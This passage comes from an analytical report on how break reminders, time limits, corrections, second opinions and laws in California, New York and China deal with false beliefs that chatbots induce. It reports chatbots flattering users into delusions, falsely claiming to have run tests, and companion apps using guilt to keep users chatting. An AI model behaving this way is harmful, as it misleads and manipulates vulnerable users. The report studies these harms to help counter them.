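A full reversal should bring a person to the belief that their remaining good evidence supports, which may not be the belief they started with. If one of the chatbot's three studies was real, the man should end at 0.33. A correction that took him back to 0.2 would have made him discard that study.

The original belief may also have been wrong. Someone who half believed a conspiracy theory before a chatbot argued for it shouldn't go back to half believing it if the correction includes good evidence against the theory. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, belief was lower after the corrective conversation than it had been at the start, which may have been the right result.

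People can also overcorrect. Someone who learns that a chatbot made up a theory of physics has reason to check the cooking advice it gave them, but not to assume the advice is wrong.

People who have forgotten their evidence can't calculate how confident they should be. They can get closer by asking what evidence they could give today to someone who had never heard the claim. This sets aside the confidence left over from the conversation and doesn't require them to remember how it grew.

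Expecting people's beliefs to return to where they started, or to the level of a control group, is reasonable only if everything the AI said was worthless and the correction adds no evidence of its own. If some of the AI's evidence was sound, people who saw only the sound evidence would be a better comparison group.

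## What can safeguards that interrupt or end a conversation do about beliefs already formed?

Interrupting a conversation with an AI can keep a false belief from growing and give it time to fade, but doesn't give the person a reason to think the belief is false. Companies and lawmakers introduced break reminders, time limits and similar safeguards mainly to reduce overuse and emotional dependence, or to prevent self-harm. None seems to have designed these measures to change what users already believe.

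### What companies do

ChatGPT has shown break reminders since August 2025. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes them as "gentle reminders during long sessions" but doesn't specify how long a session must be. The pop-up asks whether this is a good time for a break and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful." OpenAI's stated aim is to keep users in control of their time. OpenAI admits that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion, but treats this as a separate problem, for which it promises better detection of distress and more honest answers. The reminder depends on the length of a session, not its content, so a student reviewing for an exam would see the same message as a man who thinks he has broken the world's encryption.

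Anthropic has let some of its models end conversations, a feature it says it developed mainly in case the models have welfare of their own (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). Claude may end a chat if the user asks it to, or if the user keeps making harmful or abusive requests after Claude has tried several times to redirect the conversation. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

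Claude's ability to end a conversation would rarely affect a delusional spiral, because users in a spiral are usually friendly to the chatbot. Even if Claude did end such a conversation, the user could immediately start a new one, or could edit an earlier message and continue from there, which would restore most of the exchanges that had supported the belief.

In October 2025, the companion app Character.AI announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters by November 25, and it limited them to two hours a day in the meantime. It cited news reports and questions from regulators about how such chats affect teenagers.

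### What the laws require

The table compares four legal rules. It uses the text of two California laws, SB 243 (LegiScan's *Companion chatbots*, 2025) and Adam's Law (GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026), and of New York's statute (New York State Senate's *Notifications*, 2025). For China's rules, it uses a full Japanese translation (City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).

| Rule | Users covered | Trigger | What happens |
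|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California, since January 2026 | Known minors | At least every three hours of continuing interaction | Reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
| Adam's Law, California, from July 2027 | Minors, or everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | One hour in a session or two hours in a day | Use stops, unless a parent has changed the limit |
| New York's companion law, since November 2025 | Everyone | Start of an interaction (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | Notice that the user is not communicating with a human |
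| China's rules on human-like AI, since July 2026 | Everyone | Every two hours of continuous use | Reminder to watch the time |

Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, will remove California's three-hour break reminder and introduce a time limit for minors. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its new duties begin on July 1 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*), so apparently neither the old law nor the new one will require break reminders or time limits for minors in the first half of 2027.

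Lawmakers gave several reasons for these rules, but correcting false beliefs was not among them. According to the California Legislature's analysis *SB 243* (2025), the bill aims to address emotional manipulation, particularly in how chatbots respond to talk of suicide. New York's governor summarized the state's requirement as "Interrupt extended use," according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. State lawmaker Alex Bores argued in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that the reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached to an AI. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, presents the Chinese rules as a way to curb emotional dependency.

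Adam's Law comes closest to dealing with beliefs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discusses delusions in *Companion chatbots* (2026), its analysis of an earlier draft, and warns that flattering chatbots distort reality by reinforcing what users already think. The final law requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from flattering children excessively or claiming to be sentient. These measures may prevent some false beliefs from forming, but they do nothing for a child who already holds one. The law's list of harms includes severe psychological harm and financial loss, but not false beliefs as such.

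The rules also don't cover many of the people whose cases have caused concern. Allan Brooks was an adult, so California's limits would have applied to him only if the company had applied them to everyone. China's rules exclude work assistants, educational tools and question-answering services unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction. A theory that began with a question about pi might develop for some time before anyone recognized the interaction as emotional. Sources also differ on what China's two-hour reminder covers. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties it to signs of dependence. In the full translation, the reminder applies to all continuous use, and users who seem dependent get a separate pop-up stating that the content is AI-generated.

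### Do interruptions make people stop?

No company or researcher appears to have published a trial of break reminders in a chatbot. The best available evidence, from other products, suggests that most people ignore such reminders.

Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied an online slot machine that began showing players a message after 1,000 consecutive games. Before the change, players stopped at that point in 5 of the 4,220 sessions that reached it. Afterward, they stopped in 45 of 4,205. The message made stopping about nine times as common, but players still continued in 99% of the sessions.

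A prompt on TikTok had a similarly small effect. According to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024, the company tested a tool that prompted teenagers once they had used the app for an hour. Their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

Chatbot users may respond differently to reminders to take a break. Someone who has finished a task may welcome a reason to leave, but someone who believes that banks will fail unless he warns them may think it irresponsible to stop. OpenAI could test this by randomly varying when reminders appear and comparing how long people stay and how soon they return. To learn whether the reminders affect beliefs, it would also need to ask people what they believed.

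The intervals between reminders are also long compared with how quickly an AI can persuade someone. The policy conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, so a dozen would fit into the three hours before the first reminder. A person who chatted for ten minutes every evening would never see one. Brooks, at his heaviest use of ten continuous hours a day, would have seen three a day under a three-hour rule. The statutes also don't define how long a pause must be to end a continuous interaction, so a company that restarted the clock after short breaks would send fewer reminders.

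A time limit doesn't depend on the user's cooperation. A limit of two hours a day would have cut Brooks's use of ChatGPT by about 80%. But Adam's Law counts only time spent on chatbots that one company controls, so a teenager who reaches the limit can switch to another company's chatbot.

Some companion apps also discourage users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that apps answered roughly 40% of 1,200 farewells with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In the paper's experiments, these tactics increased engagement after goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly because people were curious or angry. A break reminder on such an app would compete with the character's appeals to stay. China's rules require services to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and Adam's Law requires companies to keep chatbots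 from discouraging children from taking breaks.

### Reminders that the AI is not human

New York's notice does address one belief, that the user is talking to a human, but few users hold it. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment already knew they were talking to an AI. Bores also acknowledged that people can know this and still respond to the AI as if it were human.

The notice would not have contradicted the beliefs in the best-known delusion cases either. James thought ChatGPT was a sentient machine, not a person. Brooks's theory didn't depend on ChatGPT being human, and he might have trusted a computer more than a person to check his mathematics.

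The reminder could even harm isolated users. The public health researchers Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that it may make them feel more alone by reminding them that their one source of support isn't a person. They also point out that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. Their argument is plausible, but it is based on related research, not on a trial of the notices that the laws require. Researchers could run a trial that gives some users a "not human" notice and others a notice that only mentions the time, then ask both groups about their loneliness a few weeks later.

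### What stopping does to a belief

Interrupting or ending a conversation limits further exposure. It may also let weak shifts in opinion fade, since people keep only about a third of the change from a single political conversation after a month. To see how much a daily limit could matter, suppose, with invented numbers, that each hour with a chatbot raises someone's belief by 1 point on a 100-point scale and that a tenth of the accumulated increase fades each day. The increase would level off near 100 points at ten hours a day, but near 20 at two hours a day, because at that level the daily fading equals the 2 points gained.

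If a two-hour limit started when the increase had reached 60 points, the increase would fall toward 20, not to zero. A complete stop would remove the remaining support, but real beliefs don't fade this regularly. In the persuasion experiments, fading seems to slow over time, and people in a three-week trial didn't become more certain when an AI kept affirming them. The example also leaves out the reasons people think of for themselves, which can sustain a belief without further conversation.

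Stopping a conversation can also help indirectly. It may let the person catch up on sleep, which could help someone with mania more than an argument would. A break also gives relatives a chance to speak and the person time to notice that a promised event hasn't happened. These benefits depend on how the person uses the time, and someone who spends it rereading old chats gets fewer of them.

Interrupting a conversation, for example with a pop-up about the time, gives the user no evidence about whether the claims made in it are true. A user who has spent weeks explaining why his theory must be true will still have those explanations after he closes the app, and he may think of more during the break.

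A sudden ending could seem to confirm a belief. One user in Moore and colleagues' chat logs thought that others wanted to suppress a discovery. If a service cut off a user like this, the user might take it as proof.

Ending a conversation might also prevent a correction. If Brooks had reached a daily limit ten minutes after he began relaying messages between ChatGPT and Gemini, he could have had only ChatGPT's latest rebuttal, with no reply to it. But the same limit might have kept the theory from growing so large in the first place.

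### Correcting claims before the conversation ends

A service could add a correction before it closes a long conversation. Costello and colleagues' corrective conversations suggest that this can work, at least in the short term. Corrections also tend to work better when they come from the source of the false claim.

But a chatbot that has helped build a theory is bad at evaluating it, as Brooks's case shows. A company could instead give the transcript to a fresh copy of the model, as Costello and colleagues did, and instruct it to list the main factual claims, check each one and explain any errors.

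The user would also need time to argue back, which a message shown as the conversation closes doesn't allow. A service might start the review well before a time limit, or exempt the review from the limit. The review could begin with the claims that matter most to the user's next plans, such as quitting a job or stopping a medication.

Correcting a claim politely in the chatbot's own voice can preserve people's trust in the chatbot, as it did in Sen and Lee's experiment. This benefits the company, but a user who has just learned that a chatbot misled him for a month arguably should trust it less.

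### Telling users later

A company could also contact people after it discovers a problem. In its post about break reminders, OpenAI acknowledged that an update earlier in 2025 had made ChatGPT too agreeable and said it had withdrawn the update. General disclosures like this had little effect in most of the experiments. A reader could easily accept that ChatGPT had flattered other people and still assume that it had not flattered him.

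A more useful notice would name the specific false claim. It might read, "In March the chatbot told you that it had tested your encryption method. It had not run a test, and the method doesn't work." Greenspan and Loftus's eyewitness experiments support this approach, though the benefit would probably be smaller for a belief about someone's life's work than for a remembered detail of a theft.

Facebook tried both kinds of notice during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 it began showing a general message with a link to the World Health Organization to people who had interacted with harmful misinformation. That December it switched to notices about the specific post it had removed, after finding that the general message confused people.

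Like other corrections, such notices would work less well the later they came. By then, the user may have told others about the claim, spent money on it or found new reasons for it. The effect of a single notice might also fade as the user forgets it, so a company would have to send a second one and measure belief again to know whether the first had worked.

Some laws already require companies to follow up when a user is at serious risk. Under Adam's Law, a company that sees a credible and imminent threat of suicide must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. China's rules require providers to intervene, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact, when a user clearly faces a major financial loss or a threat to their life. Joe Alary's spending on his theory of physics might have counted as such a loss. Neither law requires the company to tell the user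 which of the chatbot's statements were false.

### A second opinion and a check on return

Another option is to have someone else look at the conversation. This helped Brooks, Alary and others see their mistake, but nobody knows how often a second opinion fails.

How a person asks for a second opinion seems to matter, since Gemini contradicted Brooks only after he worded his question neutrally. A service could offer a button that removes the user's name, the compliments and the chatbot's persona, then sends the bare claims to another model or a qualified person. Pasting in the whole conversation would be riskier, because chatbots in the *DelusionEval* tests often continued other people's delusional conversations.

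A review also requires a record of the conversation. The June 2026 draft of Adam's Law would have made chatbots permanently delete a child's conversations within 48 hours by default, unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. This would have protected privacy and kept chatbots from building on old conversations, but it would also have destroyed evidence a parent or doctor might need to work out where a belief had come from. The final law instead turns off the chatbot's memory by default. For users aged 16 or older, saving past conversations they can choose to continue doesn't count as memory if the company doesn't use them to build lasting profiles. In China, users have a right to copy or delete their chat history.

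The Human Line's moderators have seen relapses among their members. To address that risk, a service could start a returning user in an empty conversation, without the old persona, and ask whether they still hold the belief before offering to continue. Asking again after a month would show whether the belief had come back.

Under Adam's Law, a company that wants to give 16- and 17-year-olds a chatbot with memory on by default needs effective safeguards. One option is to keep the memory from reinforcing or extending earlier conversations on risky topics. This could stop a chatbot from bringing up a teenager's delusion in a later conversation, but it would not correct the delusion. The company also decides which topics count as risky.

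### Privacy, mistaken flags and the power to correct

All these measures except a voluntary second opinion require a company to examine private conversations for signs of false belief. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and religion, and some would stop if they knew a reviewer might read what they wrote. Automated review reduces the number of people who read the conversations but makes more mistakes than human review.

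Even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many people, because serious cases are rare. By OpenAI's 2025 estimate, about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 504,000 people correctly and 8 million by mistake, so 6% of its flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, 39% of its flags would be right.

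How much harm a mistaken flag does depends on the response it triggers. Offering someone an optional second opinion on a business plan is harmless. It is harmful to mistake a novelist's story about dragons for her real beliefs and report them to her emergency contact. It would therefore make sense to use cautious measures when a flag is uncertain, and stronger ones only when the person also seems to be in danger.

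The harder objection is that a provider would decide which beliefs need correcting. A company can say with authority that its chatbot never ran a test, but not whether a user's grandmother watches over him or whether a wealth tax is fair. It might also avoid admitting errors that could help a user sue it, or be quicker to correct claims that embarrass its business partners than other claims.

China's rules requiring reminders every two hours also prohibit content that opposes "socialist core values" or spreads rumors. If a government with such rules also required notices about false beliefs, providers might have to send them to people simply because the government disliked their political views.

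A narrower duty would avoid much of this problem. It could cover only factual claims that the chatbot made and that an outside reviewer can check, such as a false claim that a study exists, that a test took place or that the chatbot sent a message. The company would correct its product's statements and leave the user to decide what to believe. This would not help people whom a chatbot misled with true but one-sided facts, or people whose beliefs can't be tested.

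### Staff who oversee an AI

The same limits apply to people who use an AI at work and are responsible for stopping it if it goes wrong. Switching the AI off prevents further bad advice, but it does not undo the effect of earlier advice on their judgment.

The closest evidence comes from Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample experiments, in which people kept making some of the AI's mistakes after the researchers removed it. Those tasks lasted minutes and involved an invented disease, so the effect may be much larger or smaller among trained staff who have worked with a system for a year.

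An analyst might use an AI for months to decide which bank transfers look suspicious, until her bank discovers that the AI overlooked a type of fraud and shuts the system down. She returns to checking transfers herself, but her sense of what an ordinary transfer looks like comes partly from thousands of the AI's decisions. If the bank tells her only that the system was biased, she has to guess which of her habits to change. Examples of transfers the AI misjudged, along with the correct answers, would help her more.

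The problem is more serious when the AI has influenced how people judge the AI itself. Staff who relied on its summaries to decide that it was safe may still think so after it is gone, and may apply the same standard to its replacement. A reviewer who has never worked with the system could reassess those decisions.

An organization can prepare for this by having staff write down their own judgment on a sample of cases before they see the AI's, so a later reviewer can tell how much their judgment has changed. It can also record which decisions relied on which AI outputs, much as Doyle's program recorded the reasons for each belief. When an output turns out to be wrong, staff can use the record to find the decisions they need to reopen. Without it, they would have to rely on their memory of what convinced them, and people who have worked with a chatbot are worse at remembering which ideas were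 their own.
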